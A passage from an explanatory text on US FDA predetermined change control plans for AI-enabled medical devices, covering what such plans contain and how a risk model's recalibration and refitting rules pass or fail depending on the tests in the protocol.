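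In the United States, makers of medical devices that contain AI can get some updates approved in advance. Congress authorised "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on them for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. Changes outside the plan may need a new application, and the maker can't use a plan to give the device a new purpose.

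A plan for a risk model might allow the maker to shift the intercept whenever the observed/expected ratio leaves an agreed range, but to refit the model only after a stated number of new events. The protection this gives depends on the tests in the protocol. The update with laboratory results would pass a protocol that checked only the overall AUC and calibration, but would fail if the protocol also required the model to catch a minimum share of cases among patients without results.
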